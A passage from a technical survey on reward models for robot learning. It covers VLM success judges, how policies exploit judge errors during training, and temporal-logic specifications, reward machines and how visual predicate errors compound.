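In their setup, the true reward depends only on the final state, so the earlier frames can't have helped by showing whether the robot followed the right process. They probably helped GPT-4o work out parts of the final state that the last frame didn't show. For example, the gripper may hide an object at the end, while an earlier frame shows where the robot put it.

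Gumbsch and colleagues' system, Demo2Reward, seems to favor judging the final frame. A second VLM looks at a VLM judge's mistakes on a few demonstrations and rewrites the judge's instruction, and the program keeps the new version if the judge makes fewer mistakes. For all four tasks in MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark, the instruction that Gumbsch and colleagues used in their main experiments refers to the final frame. Three of the four instructions also tell the judge to ignore motion or intermediate steps.

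Gumbsch and colleagues told the second VLM that success means completing the task in the last frame, and to avoid criteria that depend on exact trajectories because the judge receives so few frames. The search could hardly have produced an instruction about the process, so its result is not independent evidence that the last frame is the best one to judge.

The original wording of one task does mention a process, grasping a stick and pulling a box with it. The optimised instruction omits the pulling and requires that the gripper holds the stick, the stick touches the box, and the box is close to a green ball. A robot could satisfy all three conditions by pushing the box there with its arm, then picking up the stick and touching the box with it.

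TOPReward shows how much a model's apparent quality can depend on the test. The paper introduced its own benchmark, ManiRewardBench, with 653 attempts at 130 tasks. It tests whether a model can track progress through the stages of a task and detect success, but it has no labels for lost progress, so a model can do well without lowering its score after a setback. On another benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, TOPReward gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 38 per cent of tasks, which is below chance.

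Missing labels can't be the whole explanation, because TOPReward also had a low value-order correlation, 0.379, on successful attempts. The setup may have contributed. Liang and colleagues ran it with one VLM, using the Robometer project's implementation, which rescales the scores to run from a minimum to a maximum. If it does this separately for each video, any attempt whose score peaks at the end gets the maximum as its final score, whether it succeeded or not. That would make final scores hard to compare between attempts. Rescaling wouldn't explain the false falls, since it doesn't change whether a curve goes up or down.

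### Filtering attempts and training against the score

A reward model that sorts finished attempts well can still be a poor training signal. Suppose a policy succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the reward model accepts a fraction h of the successes and a fraction f of the failures. The average reward is then

p·h + (1 − p)·f.

With 100 finished attempts, p = 0.5, h = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the model accepts 45 successes and two or three failures. About 95 per cent of the accepted attempts are real successes, which is good enough for most training datasets. The attempts already exist, so f stays fixed.

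In training, f depends on what the policy does. Suppose the only failures the model accepts are those in which the robot holds the cup just above the mat. A policy that does this every time has p = 0 and f = 1, so its average reward is 1. A policy that always puts the cup down properly averages only 0.9, because the model rejects some successes. Training would favour the wrong policy, even though the model made few mistakes on the original attempts.

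Gumbsch and colleagues observed this in a simulated task where a robot must place a nut on a peg. Their VLM judge scored every step. It accepted 5.3 per cent of clips cut from demonstrations when the task was unfinished, but only 0.6 per cent when it was complete. The policy trained on these rewards earned more and more reward but never completed the task.

Demo2Reward is designed to prevent such false rewards. It chooses the instruction that maximises

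(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 · (share of successes accepted),

so avoiding a false success counts a hundred times as much as recognising a real one. The table shows how often the judge accepted clips from the demonstrations before and after optimisation.

| Simulated task | Successes accepted, before | Successes accepted, after | Failures accepted, before | Failures accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
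| Put a can in its place | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |

In the square-nut task, the optimised judge missed 93 per cent of the successes in the demonstrations, but policies trained with it still did better than those trained with the original judge. A missed success slows learning because the robot gets no credit for a good attempt, but a false success teaches it the wrong behaviour. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward's success rate after about 100 attempts was 20 per cent higher than the original judge's and about the same as with a hand-written success test.

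The zeros in the last column come from the same demonstrations that Gumbsch and colleagues used to choose the instructions. Those clips show unfinished versions of good attempts. A policy in training can fail in ways that no demonstrator would, and the judge may accept some of those failures.

RoboReward shows the difference between the two uses most clearly. It was one of the best filters in Liang and colleagues' tests, but the policies Gumbsch and colleagues trained with it on the MetaWorld tasks achieved no meaningful success. The comparison is loose, because one test used videos of real robots and the other used a simulator. The training tasks were also hard, with success peaking at around 60 to 80 per cent even with the true reward.

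Training can also improve a policy in one respect while making it worse in another. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training against a fixed visual reward increased both the number of successes and the number of attempts with the wrong object. The success rate alone would not have shown the second effect. Quevedo and colleagues' prompt carries a similar risk. Because their videos have a low resolution, it tells GPT-4o to accept any object that the robot puts in the basket, even if the instruction names a different one. This is reasonable for comparing finished attempts, but a policy trained on the same verdicts would receive the same reward for the wrong object as for the right one.

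The same applies to order and manner. If a reward model doesn't detect whether the robot rinsed the cup before filling it, a policy trained on it will use whichever order is easier. Liang and colleagues recommend testing reward models first on choosing between candidate actions or attempts, then on rejecting behaviour already known to be bad, and then on small, controlled updates to a policy. They put full training against the score last because it gives the policy the most opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

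## Describing a process in temporal logic

A reward model may give a high score to a robot that filled a cup before rinsing it. If a person can name the events that matter, they can instead write the rule as a formula and have a program check it. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It combines predicates, such as "the cup is level", with operators that refer to time. The check depends on evaluating the predicates correctly, and this section assumes for now that the program always does.

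### Always, eventually and until

Much of the research uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977 for specifying how computer systems should behave. A labelling function L lists the predicates that are true at each step. A trajectory then becomes a sequence of lists, such as {level}, {level, rinse}, {level}, and a formula is either true or false of the whole sequence. LTL uses the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), along with four operators for time:

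| Formula | Name | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true at step i + 1 |
| F p | eventually | p is true at step i or some later step |
| G p | always | p is true at step i and every later step |
| p U q | until | q is true at some step j, now or later, and p is true at every step from i up to the one before j |

Two of these operators, F and G, are abbreviations. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) defines F p as "true U p" and G p as ¬F ¬p, which means that p is never false.

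Operators can also be nested. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three classic control exercises as formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G up. F only requires the car to reach its goal, whereas F G requires the pendulum to eventually stay up.

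### Formulas for the cup

Short formulas can express the requirements that a final picture leaves out. In the table, "rinse" and "fill" are each true only at the step that completes that action, so one long rinse doesn't count as several.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep the cup level | G level |
| Shut the drawer and leave it shut | F G closed |
| Rinse before filling | (¬fill U rinse) ∧ F fill |
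| Rinse at least twice | F(rinse ∧ X F rinse) |
| Rinse exactly once | ¬rinse U (rinse ∧ X G ¬rinse) |
| Move no faster than v | G(speed ≤ v) |

The order formula has two parts. The first requires the robot to rinse the cup and forbids filling it before the rinse. The second requires the robot to fill the cup.

The formula for rinsing at least twice needs the X because "eventually" includes the present step. Without the X, the formula would be F(rinse ∧ F rinse), which is true after a single rinse.

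Joined with ∧, the rules for level, speed, order and a single rinse reject all four faulty ways of delivering half a cup of water, even though they end on the same frame as the correct one. But G level applies to the whole attempt, including when the cup is under the tap and the robot may need to tilt it. The formula G(¬carrying ∨ level) requires the cup to be level only while the robot is carrying it.

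LTL can also describe the task of the patrolling robot, which must keep returning to the kitchen and the hall. The formula is G F kitchen ∧ G F hall, which means that at every step, the robot must still visit each room again. Abel and colleagues' robot, which may choose any direction but must never change it, has the formula G left ∨ G right ∨ G up ∨ G down. No Markov reward on the robot's position can express that task, but the formula can if the labelling function also labels the robot's actions.

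### Turning a formula into a machine

To check a formula during an attempt, a program can rewrite it after every step so that it contains only what the robot still has to do. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, use this procedure, called progression, which Bacchus and Kabanza developed for planning. If σ is the current list of true predicates, the rule for "until" is

prog(σ, p U q) = prog(σ, q) ∨ (prog(σ, p) ∧ (p U q)).

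Either q is true now and the requirement is met, or p is true now and the whole requirement carries over to the next step. A plain predicate becomes "true" if it is on the list and "false" otherwise.

Let φ be the order formula, (¬fill U rinse) ∧ F fill. There are four cases:

- If the robot neither rinses nor fills, both parts carry over and φ stays the same.
- If it rinses first, the first part becomes true and F fill remains.
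- If it then fills, F fill becomes true and the task is complete.
- If it fills before any rinse, the first part becomes false and nothing the robot does later can repair it.

The remaining formula is therefore always φ, F fill, "true" or "false". Each of these can serve as a state of a small finite-state machine, assuming the robot can't rinse and fill in the same step:

| Machine state | Still to do | After a rinse | After a fill | After neither |
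|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | φ | u₁ | failed | u₀ |
| u₁ | F fill | u₁ | done | u₁ |

Vaezipoor and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true, −1 when it becomes false and 0 at every other step. The attempt ends when the formula becomes true or false.

With these rewards attached, the table describes a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a finite set of states with a starting state, a set of terminal states and two functions. One function gives the next machine state from the current one and the list of true predicates. The other assigns a reward function to each machine state, so the same event can earn different rewards at different stages. An ordinary Markov reward is a reward machine with one state.

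A designer can also draw the machine without writing a formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an office robot that has to deliver coffee without stepping on decorations. The machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the robot picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot delivers it. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the attempt with no reward.

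Progression never determines whether F G closed holds, because a drawer that is shut now may open later. For such formulas, Jackermeier and Abate use a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads endless sequences and accepts those that take it through certain states infinitely often. The agent also gets an action that changes the machine state without moving the robot. Taking this action commits the agent to keeping the drawer shut from then on, and the run fails if the drawer opens again.

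### Learning with the machine state

The reward for rinsing and then filling depends on history only through the machine state u. If the agent receives the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the world, the reward is Markov again and standard learning algorithms apply. One of them is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted return from taking action a. Each step of learning goes as follows:

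1. The agent reads the world state s and the machine state u.
2. It takes the action with the highest estimate, or occasionally a random one.
3. The world moves to a new state s′, and the labelling function lists the predicates that are now true.
4. The machine moves to u′ and outputs the reward r.
5. The agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the new pair:

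q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α·[r + γ·max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)].

The maximum is over the next actions a′ and is 0 if the attempt has ended. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose one action rinses the cup and another fills it, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at 0. In the first attempt, the robot rinses and then fills. Filling gives a reward of 1, so the estimate for filling in u₁ rises to 0.5. In the second attempt, the robot fills immediately and gets a reward of −1, so the estimate for filling in u₀ falls to −0.5. In the third, it rinses first. Rinsing gives no reward but leads to u₁, where the best estimate is 0.5, so the estimate for rinsing in u₀ becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. With more practice, the three estimates approach 1, −1 and 0.9. The cup is opaque and may look the same throughout, but the robot learns to rinse it in machine state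 u₀ and fill it in u₁.

A learner can reuse recorded steps, much as in relabelling. The tap responds the same way in every machine state, so a fill recorded in u₁ also shows what reward a fill in u₀ would have earned. Camacho, Varley and colleagues describe a method of this kind in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, which trains a separate policy for each machine state and shares the recorded steps among them.

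Their own experiments suggest that the machine state helps even when the camera shows everything the robot needs to know. A simulated arm had to stack one red block on another, choosing at each step between picking and placing. The reward at each step was

γ·P(u′) − P(u), with P(u) = γᵈ,

where d is the number of machine steps left to the goal. Moving one step closer earns γ·γᵈ⁻¹ − γᵈ = 0. With γ = 0.7, an action that leaves the robot two steps from the goal earns 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147. This reward gives feedback throughout the task without changing which policy is best.

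With both blocks on the table, the correct values were 0 for picking and −0.147 for placing. A network that received only the image estimated −0.073 and −0.090, too close to choose reliably. A network that also received the machine state estimated −0.021 and −0.152. On longer tasks, the version with the machine state learned good policies in a sixth of the training steps. Camacho and colleagues programmed the predicate detectors by hand, so the network didn't have to learn them.

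### From one formula to any formula

Rewarding an agent for satisfying a formula is an older idea than reward machines. In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues attached rewards to formulas about the past, because a reward should depend only on what has already happened. In their logic, the agent receives the reward for filling a rinsed cup at any step where "fill" is true and "rinse" was true at some earlier step. Several formulas together can give a larger reward for a faster response. If delivering coffee within one, two and three steps of a request earns r₁, r₂ and r₃ respectively, a delivery after one step earns all three, while one after three steps earns only r₃.

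Their algorithm works backwards from each reward formula, finding what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. It repeats this until it has every fact about the past that could matter, then attaches those facts to the states as labels. The result is an ordinary decision problem that a planner can solve if it knows how the world responds to actions. Reward machines also add information about the past to the state, but for agents that have to learn how the world responds.

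A policy trained for one machine can still do only one task. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained a policy π(a|s, φ) that takes the formula as an input, as a goal-conditioned policy takes a picture. After each step, the program progresses the formula and gives the policy what remains. They prove that the best policy given this input does as well as the best policy given the entire history.

The test grid had 49 squares, 24 of which held letters. The formulas required the agent to visit letters in certain orders, and some also listed letters to avoid. The program drew these avoidance tasks at random from more than 970 million possibilities, so most test formulas were new to the agent. The table shows the average total reward on these tasks, where completing a task earns 1 and breaking a rule earns −1.

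| Input to the policy | Formulas like those in training | Longer sequences | More sequences in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining formula | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Effect of each letter on the formula | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Original formula, with a memory network | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |

The policy in the last row had to learn which parts of the formula it had completed, and it did far worse. The policy in the middle row is given only whether each letter would advance the task, break it or have no effect, so it can choose a next step that makes a later one impossible. In another test, the agent had to reach a blue square and then a red or a green one. Each of two rooms had a blue square, and the doors locked behind the agent. A policy that looked only for the nearest useful step entered the wrong room half the time.

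Vaezipoor and colleagues' method gives the agent no reward for a patrol such as G F kitchen, because the formula never becomes true or false after finitely many steps. Jackermeier and Abate's system, DeepLTL, can learn these tasks. It converts the formula into a Büchi automaton and lists the paths through it that lead to success. Each path becomes a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid on the way. For the cup, the sequence is "reach rinse while avoiding fill, then reach fill". This resembles a list of subgoal images, but it uses predicates instead of pictures and can include prohibitions, which pictures can't express.

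DeepLTL trains on random sequences, starting with single steps. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for reaching something it should avoid. When given a new formula, it selects the path with the highest estimated return. If the task is to reach a green or a yellow region without touching a blue one, it can choose the region with the safer route.

Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action on 16 complex formulas in three simulated worlds, running 2,500 episodes for each. DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 86 to 100 per cent, and LTL2Action's from 7 to 100 per cent. DeepLTL was also usually faster. On one task, in which a robot drives between coloured zones, DeepLTL averaged 303 steps and LTL2Action 424. In endless tasks of visiting zones in turn, DeepLTL completed more rounds than GCRL-LTL, the only earlier system that could attempt them. On one of these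 tasks, DeepLTL averaged 4.2 rounds and GCRL-LTL 3.1.

These are navigation tasks in worlds that supply the predicates without error. Vaezipoor and colleagues list noisy predicates as an open problem. DeepLTL's training objective also rewards speed, so training may produce a fast policy instead of one that satisfies the formula slightly more often.

### By how much a trajectory satisfies a formula

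An LTL formula that limits a cup's tilt is violated equally whether the cup tips one degree too far or turns upside down. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) works with measured quantities, so it can measure the size of the violation. Its operators also have time bounds. For example, G[0,4] means "always, from now until four steps from now".

The grade is the formula's robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, build it up from the margins of the individual predicates:

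| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| tilt ≤ 10 | 10 − tilt |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ between steps a and b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ between steps a and b |

Suppose a robot carries a cup to a mat in five steps. It must keep the tilt within 10 degrees and bring the cup within 5 centimetres of the mat's centre.

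| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt (degrees) | 2 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Margin, 10 − tilt | 8 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Distance (centimetres) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Margin, 5 − distance | −35 | −25 | −15 | −5 | 3 |

The robustness of G[0,4](tilt ≤ 10) is the smallest margin in the third row, which is 1. The robustness of F[0,4](distance ≤ 5) is the largest margin in the last row, which is 3. The robustness of both requirements together is the smaller of these two values, 1. If the cup had tilted 14 degrees at step 2, the tilt margin at that step and the robustness of the whole formula would both have been −4.

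This last calculation compares degrees with centimetres. Measuring distance in millimetres would multiply the distance margins by ten and could change which requirement determines the result, so the designer has to choose the scales carefully.

### Why robustness is a sparse training signal

Because robustness is a minimum, good moments can't make up for a bad one. This makes it a strict test of a maintenance goal, but it also gives a learning agent little guidance. A cup that tilts 14 degrees once has a robustness of −4, and so does a cup that tilts 14 degrees at all five steps. An agent that learned to correct four of the five would not improve its score. A small change in tilt affects the score only at the worst step, so the gradient is zero at the others.

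"Eventually" has the opposite bias, because only the best moment counts. Combining requirements can hide progress on one of them. If the cup never gets closer to the mat than 40 centimetres, the robustness of the combined formula is −35 whether the robot holds the cup at 14 degrees or perfectly level.

A common remedy is to replace the maximum with a weighted average that favours the largest values. Torshizi and colleagues use

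max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ Σ xᵢ·exp(β·xᵢ) / Σ exp(β·xᵢ),

with β = 30, and obtain the minimum by reversing the signs. Every moment now has some influence, but how much depends on the units. In the smooth minimum, a margin 0.1 above the worst one gets about 5 per cent of its weight. A margin a full unit above gets less than a trillionth, so with tilt in degrees the agent would still learn almost entirely from the worst moment. A smaller β spreads the influence more evenly, but the average then drifts further from the true minimum and can come out positive for an attempt that narrowly breaks the rule.

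### Counting, possibility and manner

No LTL formula can express "press the button an even number of times", a classical limit of the logic. A machine with two states can express it by switching states at every press. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines can express any regular language, meaning any pattern that a finite-state machine can recognise. But reward machines can't count without an upper bound, so they can't express "wipe the table as many times as you rinsed the cup" unless the designer caps the number of rinses.

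Bounded counts are possible but can take many states. A machine for exactly N presses needs N + 2 states, one for each count from 0 to N and one for too many. With separate counts, the numbers of states multiply, so requiring exactly ten rinses and ten wipes in any order takes 11 × 11 = 121 states, plus one for too many of either. Formulas grow too. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms in LTL. In STL it is G[0,99] a, but a program that checks it still has to count the steps.

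Exact delays can require far more labels than counts. Bacchus and colleagues consider a reward that depends on whether P was true exactly n steps ago. The agent has to remember whether P was true at each of the last n steps, which takes 2ⁿ labels, or 1,024 for a delay of ten steps.

LTL also can't express Skalse and Abate's instruction that a robot must always be able to return to its starting state, because an LTL formula is evaluated on one trajectory at a time and the instruction depends on what the robot could have done.

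A formula can specify the manner of an action only in terms of something the robot can measure. "Gently" could become G(force ≤ 5 newtons), but only if the robot has a force sensor and a person has decided that five newtons is gentle. A force limit might be enough for wiping a window, but it probably isn't for stroking a cat, where someone would first have to find a signal that distinguishes a gentle stroke from a rough one.

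### Learning without a deadline

Yang and colleagues found a limit on learning that applies even if the formula is short and the predicates are perfect. Suppose a cupboard has two unmarked buttons. One opens it and the other jams it permanently, but each press has an effect only with probability p. The task is F open. The best policy is to keep pressing the right button, which is certain to succeed eventually. But if neither button has had an effect during training, the robot can only guess which is which.

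To limit the probability of learning a bad policy to δ, the robot needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

practice presses. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 presses if p is 0.01 and 16,094 if p is 0.0001. Since the robot doesn't know p, no fixed amount of practice is enough to guarantee a nearly optimal policy.

Yang and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every LTL formula whose truth can't be settled within a fixed number of steps, including F open, G level and F G closed. Adding a deadline restores the guarantee. If the robot has only 50 presses, a button that works once in 10,000 presses barely affects its chance of success, so the robot can do almost as well without knowing about it.

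A designer who knows a lower limit on p can also get a guarantee. Discounting is another option, because it makes distant successes count for little. Yang and colleagues conjecture that discounted versions of these objectives are learnable in their sense.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every possible environment, and DeepLTL learned endless patrols in simulation without such a guarantee. Yang and colleagues found that several existing algorithms did learn good policies, but the amount of practice they needed rose steeply as p fell. Most of a kitchen robot's attempts have a time limit anyway, so it makes sense to write that limit into the formula.

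### Splitting a formula into subtasks

Torshizi and colleagues' system, STeP, uses STL to control a robot arm without training a policy on the formula. A VLM translates a written instruction into a formula with two kinds of parts: standing constraints, which must hold throughout, and goals, which the robot must achieve in order within certain time windows. If the constraints are χ₁ to χₚ, the formula is

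G χ₁ ∧ … ∧ G χₚ ∧ goal₁ ∧ … ∧ goalₙ.

The program then splits it into n subtasks, and subtask j has the formula

goalⱼ ∧ G χ₁ ∧ … ∧ G χₚ.

Suppose the robot has to open a drawer, pick up a can and put it in the drawer, all without touching a glass. Every subtask includes all the constraints, so the rule about the glass applies until the end. If only the first subtask included that rule, the robot could knock the glass over while carrying the can. The program starts the next subtask when the robustness of the current goal reaches zero.

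Each goal predicate has a matching skill, so "grasped" calls the picking program. A planner finds a collision-free path, and a controller then chooses movements for the next 1.6 seconds that stay near the path and keep the robustness high. If a constraint fails or a goal's time window closes, the VLM receives a record of recent robustness values and makes a new plan. In one test, a ketchup bottle stopped a drawer from closing. STeP removed the bottle and closed the drawer in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 when the VLM didn't receive the record.

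The main test was LIBERO-Constrained, a set of 49 simulated tasks with added constraints. An attempt counted as a safe success only if the robot completed the task and met every constraint. The comparison included a small VLA called SmolVLA and a version of STeP in which the VLM writes a cost function instead of a formula.

| Type of constraint | SmolVLA | Cost function | STeP |
|---|---|---|---|
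| Spatial, such as areas to avoid | 22% | 17% | 74% |
| Logical, such as the order of steps | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| Temporal, such as waiting or deadlines | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Combined | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| All | 14% | 20% | 80% |

The gap between STeP and SmolVLA partly reflects their inputs. In simulation, STeP read the objects' identities and positions directly from the simulator, whereas a VLA works from camera images. On the standard version of the benchmark, without the constraints, SmolVLA's reported success rate was slightly higher than STeP's (87 per cent versus 82 per cent).

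The version with a cost function is a closer comparison, and it suggests that the formula matters most for timing. But that version completed only 27 per cent of the tasks even when constraint violations didn't count, compared with 88 per cent for STeP, so much of its low score comes from failing at the task itself. The benchmark is also small, with eight logical tasks and eleven temporal ones.

On a real robot arm, STeP had to estimate the objects' positions with a depth camera and an image-labelling program. It still achieved more safe successes than the cost-function version in all four groups of tasks, by up to 45 percentage points.

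The controller plans only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a distant deadline has little effect on the robot's movements until it is nearly due. If the robot falls behind schedule, it has little chance to catch up. STeP also relies on a fixed library of predicates and skills. The VLM can combine predicates in new ways but can't create new ones, so a request to handle a glass gently has no effect on the formula unless the library already includes a suitable measure of force or speed.

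## Reading the predicates from camera images

The formula G level is easy to check if a program knows at every step whether the cup is level. A camera supplies only coloured pixels, so the program first has to turn each image into a truth value. A predicate whose truth value comes from camera images is called a visual predicate. DeepLTL and LTL2Action avoided this problem because their simulated worlds supplied the truth values without error. A robot in a kitchen will sometimes misread a predicate, and checking a rule that covers a whole attempt takes hundreds of readings, any of which could be wrong.

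### From pixels to true or false

The most direct method is a trained classifier. People label frames as "drawer open" or "drawer closed", and a network learns to label new ones. A small network can run on every frame, but each new predicate needs its own labels, and a classifier trained in one kitchen may fail in another. Small changes are hard to detect even in a familiar scene. For example, Mem-0's classifier classified failed button presses as successful.

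A VLM needs no new labels, because the program can query it in words, such as "Is the cup level?" But checking five predicates in every frame of a 30-second attempt, filmed at ten frames a second, takes 1,500 queries. HeLM queries only at intervals, so it can miss a short event. A yes-or-no answer is enough to evaluate an LTL formula, but it can't be used to compute robustness because it gives no margin.

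A program can also locate the objects and calculate the predicate from their positions. A detector finds the cup and the mat in the image, a depth camera or a second view gives their positions in the room, and "on the mat" becomes a limit on the distance between them. This gives a margin as well as a truth value. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes one such system, LIMP, which translates an instruction into an LTL formula, finds the objects that the formula mentions, and builds a map for that instruction, including the regions the robot must avoid. A planner then looks for a path that satisfies the formula. On two sets of instructions with complex constraints, LIMP produced correct plans for 65 and 79 per cent of the instructions. Two earlier planners based on language models did not exceed 38 per cent on either set. These figures measure only planning, and a correct plan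 can still fail when the robot carries it out.

Geometry can also go out of date. In another of Quartey's examples, a robot takes a ball from under a table and leaves it beside a conifer. If the program keeps using the original map, it will still treat "the ball is under the table" as true, and the robot will look there the next time someone asks for the ball. Quartey's second system, REALM, moves the ball in its 3D model to the planned position and then corrects the surroundings using new images. He tested it with simulated plans and computer-generated images, so the tests don't show whether the map would stay accurate if a real gripper dropped the ball on the way.

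The last option is to give the policy the formula and features of the camera image, without computing any truth values. The policy learns from examples which movements satisfy which formulas. A single misread frame then cannot trigger a false alarm, but nobody can look up whether the policy treated the cup as level.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a program wrongly reads "level" as false in 1 per cent of frames, and the errors are independent. A robot carries a cup perfectly for 30 seconds, which gives 300 frames. The program judges G level to be true only if it reads every frame correctly, and the probability of that is

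0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049.

It therefore rejects about 19 of every 20 perfect attempts. To accept 95 per cent of them, it could misread no more than about one frame in 5,800.

"Eventually" fails in the opposite direction, because a single false positive satisfies it. The table shows the effect of a 1 per cent error rate on four formulas over 300 frames.

| Formula | What really happens | Error in 1% of frames | Wrong verdicts |
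|---|---|---|---|
| G level | The cup stays level | "Level" read as false | 95.1% |
| F rinse | The robot never rinses | "Rinse" read as true | 95.1% |
| Exactly one rinse | The robot rinses once | "Rinse" read as true in another frame | 95.0% |
| F G closed | The drawer ends up shut | "Closed" read as false | 1.0% |

The last formula does much better because only the reading at the last step matters when an attempt has a fixed end. A goal image has the same advantage, since a judge that compares only the last frame with a photograph can make at most one mistake per attempt, while a judge of the whole process can make up to 300.

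Robustness has a similar problem. Suppose a cup leans by a constant 8 degrees and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The largest of 300 independent measurements will typically be nearly 3 degrees too high. A program that uses the largest measurement will therefore estimate the tilt at about 11 degrees and report that the robot broke a 10-degree limit.

The assumption of independent errors is pessimistic here, because a shadow or a passing hand tends to spoil many frames in a row. If errors come in blocks of 30 frames, the attempt contains only ten separate chances for an error, and the program accepts 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of perfect attempts.

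### Tolerances and agreeing frames

The simplest remedy is to weaken the rule. If the cup has to be level in 97 per cent of frames instead of all of them, the program can tolerate nine bad readings out of 300. A perfect attempt produces three on average, so the program accepts about 99.9 per cent of perfect attempts. But a robot that gets few bad readings can now tip the cup in several frames without penalty.

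The designer can instead keep the rule and require several frames to agree, for example by having the program report a tilt only after three consecutive readings of "not level". If errors are independent, the probability of a false alarm at any one position is 0.01³, or one in a million, so the probability over a whole attempt is at most about 0.03 per cent. However, the program then can't detect a tilt that lasts only one or two frames. At ten frames a second, it misses anything shorter than about a fifth of a second, which may be long enough to spill water or press a button.

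Agreement helps only when the frames provide separate evidence. If a shadow makes the cup look tilted for 30 frames, all three readings will agree on the wrong answer. Errors build up more slowly when they cluster like this, but the clustering also makes voting less useful. A second camera on the other side of the counter would help more than a third frame from the same camera, because the shadow is less likely to make the cup look tilted from both sides.

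### Keeping a probability for each machine state

A reward machine uses these readings to track progress, so one misread frame can have lasting effects. In the machine for rinsing before filling, a false reading of "fill" at the start moves the machine permanently to "failed". A false reading of "rinse" moves it to the state in which the robot may fill the cup, even though the cup is still dirty.

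The program can avoid committing itself by keeping a probability b(u) for each machine state u. Suppose the detector gives a probability P(σ) to each possible list σ of true predicates. The updated probability of state u′ is then

b′(u′) = Σ b(u)·P(σ),

where the sum covers every pair of u and σ that leads to u′.

Suppose the robot has tried to rinse the cup, and the detector gives an 80 per cent probability that it succeeded. Filling the cup earns a reward of 1 if the rinse succeeded and −1 if it didn't, so filling it now earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Rinsing again in clear view first guarantees a reward of 1 one step later, which is worth 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. Rinsing again is therefore better unless the probability that the first rinse succeeded is above 95 per cent. A program that kept only the most likely machine state would make the robot fill the cup immediately.

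This update treats each reading as new evidence, which can cause serious errors. Suppose a glint on a dry cup gives "rinse" a probability of 10 per cent in every frame. After 30 frames, the program puts the probability that a rinse has occurred at 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, although every frame shows the same glint. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats the true machine state as hidden, so the agent has to infer it, and warns that naive approaches have pitfalls. A better estimate would use the whole history of images, so that the program can recognise repeated evidence.

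### Hand-written detectors

Early work on reward machines and camera images assumed that this problem had a solution. Camacho and colleagues assumed error-free detectors in their 2021 block-stacking experiments. For a real robot, they suggested hand-written rules based on sensor data, or networks trained to detect each object, but tested neither.

They did automate building the machine. A program converts each frame of a demonstration into a list of true predicates, such as "red block in hand". Each distinct list becomes a state, and the program connects two states if one directly followed the other in a demonstration.

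A machine built this way depends only on the current list of predicates. If a detector misreads one frame, the next correct reading puts the machine back in the right state. This relies on Camacho and colleagues' assumption that the present scene determines what the robot should do next. A rule such as "rinse before filling an opaque cup" needs a lasting record of whether the cup was rinsed, and a detector's mistake would persist in that record.

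The network without predicates, which couldn't reliably choose between picking and placing with two red blocks, also struggled with a red and a green one. It learned the task when one block was larger than the other, and also when the simulator changed the blocks' colour whenever the gripper was holding one. The image contained the necessary information in every case, but the network learned to use it only when the difference was conspicuous.

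With frequent rewards, predicates cut training in the longer task with three blocks from 10,000 steps to 2,000 (a factor of five, although the paper's abstract gives six). Without frequent rewards, the network with predicates never learned a good policy.

### From a video to a set of formulas

Programmers supplied the predicates for Camacho and colleagues. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM to find the relevant predicates in a video of a person doing the task and to write STL formulas with them. The video determines which events matter and their order. Successful attempts by the robot then supply the numbers, such as how close counts as "near".

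In the first step, the VLM turns the video into an event trace, a structured list of events, their order and any conditions that persist. It must use a fixed vocabulary that includes "grasped", "released", "at goal" and "static". It also labels each event as essential, a likely end result, or incidental. These labels are best guesses, because a single demonstration can't show which of its features the robot has to copy.

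In the second step, the VLM receives the trace and writes several formulas, leaving every number as a symbol. One of the formulas for pushing a cube to a target is

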